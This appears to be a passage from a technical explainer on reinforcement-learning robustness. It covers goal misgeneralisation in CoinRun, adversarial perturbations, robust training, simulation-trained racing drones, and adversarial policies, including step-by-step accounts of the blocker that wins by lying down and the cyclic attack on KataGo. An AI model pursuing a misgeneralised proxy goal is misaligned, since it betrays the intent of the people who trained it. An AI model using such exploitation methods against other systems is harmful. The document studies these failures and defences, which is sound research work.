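The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation and the policies could not. The colour changes are also hard to interpret, because the PPO agents received greyscale images, in which a red boxer is darker than the usual white one and may be easier to confuse with his black opponent. Neither point explains the Pong result, which involved no colour change and did not depend on a comparison with people.

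Some agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues found that recolouring had little effect on these agents, as one would expect. An object-based agent that decides using simple tree-shaped rules lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in object-based agents' scores; an agent with a perfect list of objects can still learn to follow the wrong one.

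### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the kangaroo's baby. The agents had concentrated on the monkeys. Removing the monkeys took away a source of points, so some drop was likely. But it also made the route to the baby safe, and PPO and IMPALA still scored nothing.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a related failure in CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills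 in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

The policies "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same return in every training level, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent will tend to learn whichever is easier. In a maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training gave it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

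Training on more levels of the same kind does not solve this problem. Generating many levels prevents an agent from memorising each one, but *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could have come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

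Levels in which the two goals conflict help far more. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as an agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. The number of training levels needed seems to depend on how often those levels separate the right cue from the wrong one.

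Designers can add such levels only if they can guess which wrong cue the agent might learn. The cue in CoinRun is obvious in hindsight, but in a company network, thousands of features may coincide with an attack in the training data, so it is much harder to guess which ones the policy relies on.

### Small changes to what the agent sees

Other experiments alter only the image that reaches the network, not the game itself. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small alteration calculated to mislead a particular network. One standard method searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the network choose a different action. This requires detailed knowledge of the network and the ability to alter its input while it runs, which few real attackers have.

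*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared a calculated perturbation with ordinary image changes, such as shifting, rotating or blurring, which require no knowledge of the network. It measured damage on a scale from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a game score that fell to a fixed minimum. In the game BankHeist, the damage was 0.98 for the calculated perturbation, 1.00 for rotating the image by 1.4 degrees, and 0.99 for shifting it by one pixel in each direction. In James Bond, a one-pixel shift did more damage than the calculated perturbation, at 0.87 compared with 0.45. In Time Pilot, no change did more than 0.67.

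A camera knocked slightly out of place could therefore do as much harm as a sophisticated attack. Lighting in drone races and the order of turns in simulated network defence can matter similarly. But Korkmaz chose the strength of each change for each game, and not all the changes were small. One setting for the game River Raid multiplies each pixel's brightness by 2.4 and then subtracts 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this turns every pixel darker than about 115 black. Korkmaz measured similarity with a neural network that approximates human perception, and by that measure even this change was smaller than the calculated perturbation. The one-pixel shifts are more convincing evidence of brittleness because they are clearly small even without a similarity measure.

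### Training for the worst case

The obvious remedy is to make the policy face difficult conditions during training. *Robust reinforcement learning* does this by choosing the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of environments, U:

max over π of [ min over E in U of J(π, E, O) ].

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes to observations, such as a faulty sensor reading, from changes to the dynamics, such as a slippery floor. A false reading does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, but a slippery floor can change the outcome even when the decision stays the same. Training against either kind of change typically includes an adversary that looks for the most harmful change within fixed limits while the agent learns to cope with it.

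The adversary can itself be a reinforcement learning agent, but training a second agent is expensive. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid this for disturbances to the agent's actions, for example when a motor turns slightly further than the policy intended. Their method estimates the worst-case return directly:

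Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ c of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s if an adversary disturbs all later actions, a′ is the policy's next action, and c is the largest disturbance allowed. Taking the minimum at every later step selects the most harmful disturbance each time, so the estimate includes the combined effect of these disturbances.

Preparing for the worst case can reduce average performance. Suppose a delivery robot can move fast, earning a reward of 100 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, or slowly, earning 70 on both. If the floor is dry 95% of the time, the fast policy averages 95 and the slow one 70. Ordinary training produces the fast policy. Robust training produces the slow one, because its worst result is 70 instead of 0, and so gives up 25 points on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure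 does beyond what the reward function measures. It also depends on whether someone can make the floor wet on purpose, since the 95% figure would then be a poor guide to how often the floor will be dry.

Nie and colleagues encountered the same conflict during training. They estimate both the normal and the worst-case return, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets their relative importance. An adjustment to the network that improves one return sometimes reduces the other. When this happens, their algorithm removes the conflicting part of each adjustment before combining the adjustments. They report that the resulting policies were more robust and kept their normal performance.

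Robust training therefore need not lower average return in practice. No robust policy can exceed the best possible average return, but ordinary training rarely achieves it, so robust training can do better. Wang and Liu (2025) report in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that their robust training improved agents' performance in the unaltered environment.

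#### Choosing the set of environments

If U is too small, it leaves out dangers, but if it is too large, the worst case may be no help in choosing a policy. For example, if the robot's designers add to U a floor that no robot can cross, both policies have a worst-case return of 0, so the objective ranks them equally.

One solution is to minimise the largest *regret*, meaning here the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the policy's return there. The fast policy's largest regret is 70, on the wet floor, and the slow policy's is 30, on the dry floor. Both have zero regret on the impassable floor, so that floor no longer affects the choice.

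*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applied this idea to games like those of Langosco and colleagues. In one maze game, the cheese was away from its usual corner in only 1% of the available levels. Agents trained with *domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random, still went to the corner. Always going there barely lowers an agent's average return, because it loses reward only in those rare levels, but its regret in them is large. Training methods that selected high-regret levels therefore presented them more often, and all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese. The selection was less reliable in another game, where one way of estimating regret did not identify the informative levels.

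When the simulator is learned from data, its designers do not know where its errors lie, so they cannot easily specify U. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. They search for the policy whose simulated return differs most from its real return, and correct the simulator where that policy goes. They prove that this search is equivalent to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. In controlled experiments on fairly simple tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best performance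 in the true environment. The method needs new real data from the regions where the simulator is wrong, which may be hard to collect when those regions involve crashes or successful attacks.

#### Changes outside the set

A policy with a guarantee for every environment in U can still fail in environments outside U. Korkmaz tested two training methods that protect against small changes to individual pixels. When she slightly brightened the whole image, policies trained with one of these methods performed far worse, while ordinary policies were almost unaffected.

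Korkmaz concludes that such training can make policies more fragile than ordinary training does, but her other results are more mixed. Blurring the image in BankHeist almost destroyed the scores of the ordinary policy (damage of 0.98) and a policy trained with one protective method (0.985), but barely affected the policy trained with the other (0.003). The comparison covered only two games, and at the fixed settings most of the changes ruined all three policies. The results support the narrower conclusion that protection against one kind of change may help, hurt or make no difference against another.

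Wang and Liu found a similar limit in Overcooked, a game in which agents make and serve soup. They placed a few extra onions or dishes around the kitchen before the game began, without moving walls or directly altering pixels. People would easily work around these objects, and an agent could have put them there itself during normal play. Standard agents earned much lower rewards after these changes, and Wang and Liu report that existing robust training methods may not be suitable for this problem.

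Training on the altered kitchens with reinforcement learning alone can fail too, because an agent that can no longer make soup earns no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu first trained their agents to act in the altered kitchens much as they had in the original one, then resumed reinforcement learning. This made the agents much more robust to misplaced objects, but the designers had to know in advance that misplaced objects were the problem.

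## Can training in simulation carry over to real drone races?

Drone racing is some of the best evidence that a policy can learn in a simulator and then compete with skilled people in the real world. The drones are small four-rotor aircraft that fly through a series of gates at up to about 100 kilometres per hour, and human pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera. Since 2022, three systems trained mainly in simulation have beaten champion pilots. Simulators now seem to reproduce the flight of a single drone well enough for a policy to carry over. Sensor errors and other drones are harder to simulate, and they cause many of the remaining crashes.

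### Swift: correcting the simulator with real flights

The earliest of the three was the University of Zurich's Swift, which Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Its perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from a camera, motion sensors and a map of the gates. Its control policy, a small neural network, turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. Only the control policy was trained with reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and it lost 5 points for a crash.

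The simulator differed from reality in two ways. It got some of the forces on the drone wrong, and it gave the policy an exact position, whereas the real perception system makes errors. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected both with *residual models*. A residual is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in a real flight, and a residual model estimates that difference for new situations. The procedure had four steps:

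1. They trained a first policy in the simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew this policy around the real track for three full races, about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras placed around a room, supplied the drone's true position.
3. They compared these recordings with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own position estimates, and fitted one residual model to each set of differences.
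4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The corrected acceleration is the simulator's prediction plus a residual:

a(s, c) = a_sim(s, c) + a_res(s, c),

where s is the drone's state and c is the thrust command. To estimate a_res, the model finds the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and averages their residuals.

This works for forces because they are much the same whenever the drone repeats a manoeuvre. Perception errors are more random, so Kaufmann and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many different errors consistent with the recorded ones. The position estimate might drift left in one simulated race and upwards in another, and the policy has to get through the gates either way. A second round of flights and corrections changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds.

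In simulated tests, the researchers compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that follows a precomputed path. All of them completed the track under idealised conditions. Once the test included realistic aerodynamics or perception errors, none of the alternatives completed a lap, while Swift's laps became only slightly slower. The alternatives improved when they had access to the same model of perception errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

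Swift then raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time, so the result shows that Swift could compete at the champions' level but not that it was better. Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two because it was slower.

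Swift's perception system relied on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The human pilots coped with such changes, and they could also fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. The residuals depend on the drone, the track and the sensors, so a new track would probably require new flights. Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

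### MonoRace: training on many simulated drones

Swift's designers controlled the laboratory, the drone and the track, as TU Delft pointed out when its own team won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. At that competition, the organisers designed the drone and the track, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace*, by Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), describes the winning system. It came out in January 2026, and DeGeurin (2026) reported in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that it appeared in *Science Robotics* in October.

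Without motion capture, the Delft team could not measure perception errors as Kaufmann and colleagues had. Instead of correcting the simulator precisely, they trained the policy to tolerate an inaccurate one. This is *domain randomisation*, and it also has four steps:

1. Estimate a nominal value for each physical parameter, such as thrust or air resistance, from real high-speed flights.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, draw a random value for each parameter from a range around its nominal value.
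3. Let the policy fly the episode without access to these values, and update it in the usual way.
4. Repeat with new values.

Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest average return over the whole range:

max over π of E_ξ[ J(π, E_ξ, O) ],

where ξ is one set of parameter values and E_ξ is the simulator with those values. Robust training, by contrast, maximises the worst return in the range. Either way, the policy can't rely on a command always producing exactly the same movement, so it has to respond to how the drone is actually moving.

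The team trained several networks during the competition and named each after its fastest real-world time in whole seconds. The table gives the ranges for three of them.

| Parameter | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust at a given motor speed | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Maximum motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Air resistance, part proportional to speed | ±20% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Air resistance, part proportional to speed squared | ±45% | ±40% | ±50% |
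| Motor response time | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |

Wide ranges encourage cautious flying. At the nominal values, the drone's maximum thrust is about six times its weight. Thrust grows with the square of motor speed, so if the first two parameters are both at the bottom of M23's range, the simulated drone has 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18 of the nominal thrust, or about 1.1 times its weight, which is barely enough to hover. The weakest drone in M16's range has a maximum thrust of about 3.7 times its weight and can make turns that would be impossible for M23's weakest drone.

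The team started M16 as a copy of M17 and trained it further with narrower ranges for several parameters. The table does not isolate the effect of randomisation on speed, because M23's reward also stopped increasing once progress exceeded 10 metres per second.

During M16's fastest race, the measured forces and motor speeds differed substantially from their nominal values, mostly by up to 30% and sometimes by more, but the drone remained stable. Kaufmann and colleagues' randomised policy had failed in their tests, so success seems to depend on how a team chooses the ranges and on the rest of the system. MonoRace also used real data to set the nominal values and to add two aerodynamic effects that matter at high speed.

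#### The knockout races

Each race was two laps of a course with 11 gates. MonoRace's fastest time was 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing, or 16.59 by the organisers' clock. No human pilot finished in under 19 seconds in the knockout tournament. MonoRace won all three of its knockout races, each against a former world champion.

The official results list no finishing time for any of these three opponents. In the final, they list none for MonoRace either, and both entries have the same "X" as other pilots and drones with no time. Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers chose the winner. UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* names the Delft team as the winner of the contest between AI and humans, but does not explain why either. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that had flown further won. The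 organisers in Abu Dhabi may have used a similar rule, but none of these accounts confirms it.

The final is therefore weak evidence that MonoRace is better than a human champion. The first two rounds are stronger evidence, because its times in both were faster than any human's in the tournament. It was also more reliable than some other AI entries, two of which recorded no time in quarter-finals they lost to human pilots.

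### Why simulation predicted lap times better than crashes

The most reliable network, M23, succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%). Most of the five failures involved hardware or work still in development. But M23's best time, about 23 seconds, was slower than the best human times, so it would have lost to a fast pilot who flew cleanly. M17, which won the time trial for AI teams, completed five of its seven flights.

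Bahnam and colleagues also flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter by up to 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were less useful because every network succeeded in roughly 90% of its simulated flights, while in reality the faster networks were less reliable.

The main reason is that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. Such errors have little effect on lap times, since a half-metre detour adds only a few hundredths of a second at racing speed, but an error of that size can cause a crash. In training, the policies had to fly through a window between 40 and 55 centimetres wide at the centre of each gate. The real opening is 1.5 metres wide, which leaves a margin of about half a metre on each side, minus half the width of the drone. If the estimated position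 is wrong by more than that, the drone can hit the gate even if the policy steers correctly for the estimated position.

Crashes are also rare, which makes their frequency hard to predict. A race includes 22 gate passages. If each carries the same independent risk, a success rate of 88.4% means a failure rate of about 0.56% per gate, or one in roughly 180 passages. A sensor problem that doubled this risk would reduce the success rate to about 78%. A simulator could therefore predict 99% of gate passages correctly and still be badly wrong about how many races end in a crash.

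Several of MonoRace's problems appeared only in real flights. Sharp turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit, and its false readings corrupted the position estimate. Two of M17's first four flights crashed for this reason. The team then programmed the drone to switch to accelerations predicted by its physical model whenever the sensor's readings differed too much from them, and the next three flights succeeded. However, by the formula used for the X-62A flights, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

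Electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the camera's images in each of ten recorded flights. The drone could finish the course with half its images corrupted, but it crashed in the flight with 75%. The camera's angle also tended to shift after an impact or a repair. To correct for this, the team flew a lap with one of its safer networks, then adjusted the assumed camera angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched those in the recorded images.

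Small delays matter too. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 metres per second, a drone travels almost half a metre in 17 milliseconds, the image delay in one of Bahnam and colleagues' simulated tests. Correcting for sensor delays in that test reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10. A University of Illinois team moved its software to a drone supplied by the organisers of the Abu Dhabi competition, according to Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*. The drone had the same specifications as the team's own, but its sensor delays varied too much, and it crashed in a test flight.

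MonoRace also depended on knowing the course. Its policies were trained on the layout of the competition track, and its vision system needed a map of the gates and relied on their rectangular shape. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people can adapt to gates of a different shape without training.

### Four drones on one track

MonoRace could not detect other drones. This did not matter in its races against a single human, but in a separate race between four AI drones it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and came third. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) explains why one-on-one races can hide this weakness. Swift led from start to finish in every race it completed against a human, so once it was ahead it was unlikely to hit its opponent.

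Geles and colleagues compared several training methods on a simulated seven-gate track. Their main measure, race completion, is the average share of a three-lap race that a drone flies before it crashes. A drone that crashes into the last of the 21 gates scores about 95%, so average completion can be 90% even if fewer than nine in ten drones finish.

Policies trained alone did worst. When four copies of such a policy raced each other, the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%. All four drones start at the same distance from the gate and have learned the same fastest route through it, so they tend to arrive in the same place at the same time.

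Training four policies together solved this problem only for that group. They learned to take different routes and almost never collided. But when each policy raced copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%. A policy that has learned to pass on the left is safe if the others pass on the right, but not if they also pass on the left. Lanctot and colleagues had found the same kind of overfitting to training partners in simpler games.

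The researchers' own method trains a policy against a varied league of opponents, 75% of them earlier versions of itself. The rest come from 20 fixed policies, four trained alone and 16 in groups. The policy completed about 90% of the race against three copies of itself, and 56% in races with eight drones, although it had never trained with more than four. Self-play without the extra opponents also reached about 90% with four drones, but did worse as more drones were added.

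The simulator also had to include the air that each drone pushes downwards, which can disturb another drone flying below. Geles and colleagues represented this with a stream of simulated particles beneath each rotor. They tested the effect with two drones flying in circles at heights half a metre apart. Policies trained with the simulated airflow sped up to escape the disturbed air, while those trained without it stayed in the disturbed air or fell behind.

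### Racing a human champion

Geles and colleagues also flew their policy on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had raced Swift. They randomised thrust, drag and inertia by only 10%, mass by 5%, and control delays by up to 40 milliseconds, and made no further adjustments after training.

In five one-on-one races, the learned policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three learned drones at once, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and Schaepper 58%. A learned drone won each of the nine races. Schaepper's best result against the three drones was second place, after two of them collided with each other.

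Schaepper was nearly as fast as the policy in normal flight. His best lap with a flying start took 5.19 seconds, compared with 5.10 for the policy. In time trials that included the start, the policy's best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than his and its best full race was 1.04 seconds faster, so almost all of its advantage came from the first lap. The policy's drones started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to take off from a stand, which may explain part of the difference. He said that falling behind early pushes pilots into riskier routes, and most of his crashes fit that description. The races are good evidence that the policy can hold a lead safely, but less evidence of how it would cope with a skilled human in front of it.

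The learned drones also had much better information than Schaepper. A system of 42 cameras measured every drone's position up to 400 times a second, and a desktop computer ran the policies. Each learned drone could respond to rivals behind or above it, while Schaepper saw only what was in front of his camera. Geles and colleagues added noise to the measurements in training and sometimes removed an opponent from the policy's observations, but a drone with a single forward-facing camera would lose sight of its rivals far more often.

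MonoRace thus handled perception but not other drones, and Geles and colleagues' policy did the reverse. Doing both is difficult. At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, every team used an identical drone, according to TU Wien Informatics. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes a race there between four AI drones that relied on onboard cameras and sensors. Two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

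### What if the other side wants a crash?

A race has some features of an adversarial setting. A rival gains when the drone crashes, can watch it fly and can change tactics between races. But rivals have little reason to cause a crash, because a mid-air collision may also end their own race. A military enemy, by contrast, might be willing to sacrifice a cheap aircraft to bring down a drone.

Geles and colleagues' training reflects the incentives of a race by penalizing every collision and, less heavily, flying too close to another drone. The policies trained alone are dangerous opponents because they cannot detect other drones, but they don't try to hit them. The 90% completion rate comes from races against copies of the same policy, which also try to avoid collisions, so it is weak evidence about the minimum of J(π, E, O) over hostile opponents.

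The policies earned a small reward for their position in the race, and some learned a mild form of hostility, blocking opponents. A hostile pilot could go further, for example by hovering in a gate or flying just above the AI drone to disturb the air around it. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), told Khaleej Times that a nearby drone can disturb an AI drone's sensors and make it lose control, and that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera. An attacker could create either condition on purpose, and could time it more easily if the policy always takes the same fast route.

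Safety and winning can also conflict. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races between policies trained in different ways, those trained alone crashed most often but won the most races. Their average lap took 4.93 seconds, compared with 4.96 for the league policy. Geles and colleagues accept that these crash-prone policies may be the better choice if only first place counts. A team with many cheap drones might use them, and its opponents would then face more dangerous flying even if nobody intended a collision.

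The final of the January 2026 championship shows how a person can benefit from such a policy's weaknesses without attacking it. Minchan Kim, a world champion pilot, beat TII's AI drone by five races to four, although the drone had set the championship's fastest lap at 12.032 seconds, according to tbreak's *Man vs Machine*. Kim often let it take an early lead while he flew clean, controlled laps, and he took advantage when it crashed. At 4–4, it clipped a gate and failed to recover, as DroneDJ (2026) also reported. Khaleej Times does not specify whether TII used reinforcement learning, so the match is only indirect evidence about learned policies.

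A more direct test would keep one drone's racing policy fixed and train a second drone to make the first one crash, with no penalty if the second drone crashes. None of the three research teams reports such a test.

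## Why do opponents find weaknesses that self-play missed?

Researchers have tested strong policies for simulated robots and the board game Go this way. They stopped each policy's training and trained a second policy purely to beat it. In both cases the second policy won most of its games, although it played terribly by ordinary standards. The strong policies had learned by self-play, which prepares a policy for opponents that play much as it does. An opponent looking for mistakes may play quite differently.

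### Exploitability

A rating or a tournament measures a policy's average result against the opponents it faces. Suppose a Go program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players but only 3% against players who know a certain trick. If one player in a thousand knows it, the program's overall win rate is 98.9%, which is too high to suggest a problem. Once the trick becomes public, many more opponents can use it, and the old win rate no longer predicts the program's results.

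*Exploitability* measures the worst case. It is how much a policy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with the value of optimal play:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over O of J(π, E, O),

where v* is the highest average return that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The measure suits two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who picks each option a third of the time averages 0 whatever the opponent does, and no policy can guarantee more, so v* = 0. Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player's average result depends on the opponent:

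| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Always rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |

The most damaging opponent always plays paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Games against a random opponent would not reveal this, because every policy breaks even on average against random play, even one that always plays rock. The rock-heavy player would even rank above an unexploitable player in a pool of opponents who favor scissors.

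Nobody can calculate an agent's worst-case result exactly in a game as large as Go. But any trained opponent gives a lower bound on how well the best opponent can do against the agent. Failing to find a damaging opponent is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because a better search might have found one.

### What self-play guarantees

Rock, paper and scissors form a *strategy cycle*, in which each beats one of the others and loses to the third. If every new version of a self-play agent learned the best reply to the version before it, the agent would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would beat its predecessor, yet the agent would be as exploitable after a million updates as at the start. Developers couldn't detect this from the agent's win rate against its current copy, because two identical players always break even on average.

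*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, avoids this by replying to the average of all past versions. An agent that starts with rock switches to paper, and as paper builds up in its history, scissors becomes the better reply. The agent keeps switching, but each option's share of its history approaches a third. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy from such an equilibrium has an exploitability of zero.

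The guarantee depends on exact best replies, which training cannot find in large games. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo, a leading Go program, had played about 57 million training games when researchers attacked it. At 300 moves a game, that is only about 17 billion positions, so its neural network has to generalise to almost all possible positions. The learning algorithm also improves a policy in small steps, so it may never find a reply that requires a long plan whose early moves look bad, such as one that uses aircraft in StarCraft II.

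A copy also has the same blind spots as the original. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, its copy will too, and will be unlikely to attack the group. The group then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the mistake.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier argument that strategy cycles should matter less as players of games like Go become more skilled. If so, a program that beats every professional should rarely lose to a weak player.

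### Robots that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had already trained the robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps in each game. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. Because the runner was fixed, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm could search for the best response to it.

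The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. The runner usually fell over or veered off course without any contact.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical one. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time. But against the blocker on the ground, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker on the ground had therefore been winning because its posture affected the runner's observations. Such an attacker can change what the other policy observes by moving, without tampering with a sensor or altering pixels.

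The runner failed against a blocker trained to beat it, but unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain this. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. Training an attacker did not always work either. In sumo wrestling, where a fall loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It did very well against one of three opponents, but worse than ordinary wrestlers against the other two.

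Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against its attacker. The runner learned to beat that attacker, but when the researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won by tripping the runner up. But these robots were not especially skilled, so the experiment left open whether a much stronger policy would have such weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead. The number of *visits* is roughly how many positions the search examines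 before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. When looking ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it improved.

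The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all of its games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a completely different attack, the *cyclic attack*, which works like this:

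1. The attacker places a few stones in an area where they look certain to die. KataGo plays around them, and its own stones join up into a ring.
2. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo is far ahead by then and often plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

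In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Until move 189, it could have saved its ring of stones with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. Its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game and often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves. These groups are rare in normal play, so self-play gives the network little practice with them.

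#### Win rates, cost and search

The cyclic attacker won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, far more visits than KataGo needs to beat any human. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players play each colour equally often, then v* is 0 and KataGo averaged −0.946 at 4,096 visits. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.946. The maximum is 1, the exploitability of someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

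Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and fewer than 2% as many games. KataGo used so much computing power that 14% of it is still about 2,200 days of work for a single V100, a high-end graphics processor. An attacker can shorten that time by using several hundred processors at once. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

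More search helped KataGo only gradually. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million, with 50 games at each level. Ten million visits take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The search uses the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the capture lies beyond those positions, the network rates the ring as safe and the search repeats the error.

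Looking further ahead can therefore correct some of these mistakes. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an attacker trained against deeper search set longer traps, raising the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games KataGo played with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

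The attacker is a poor player. In more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it reached roughly novice level, and an amateur on the research team beat it easily. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so strategy cycles persist even at superhuman strength.

#### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the attacker still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

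People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

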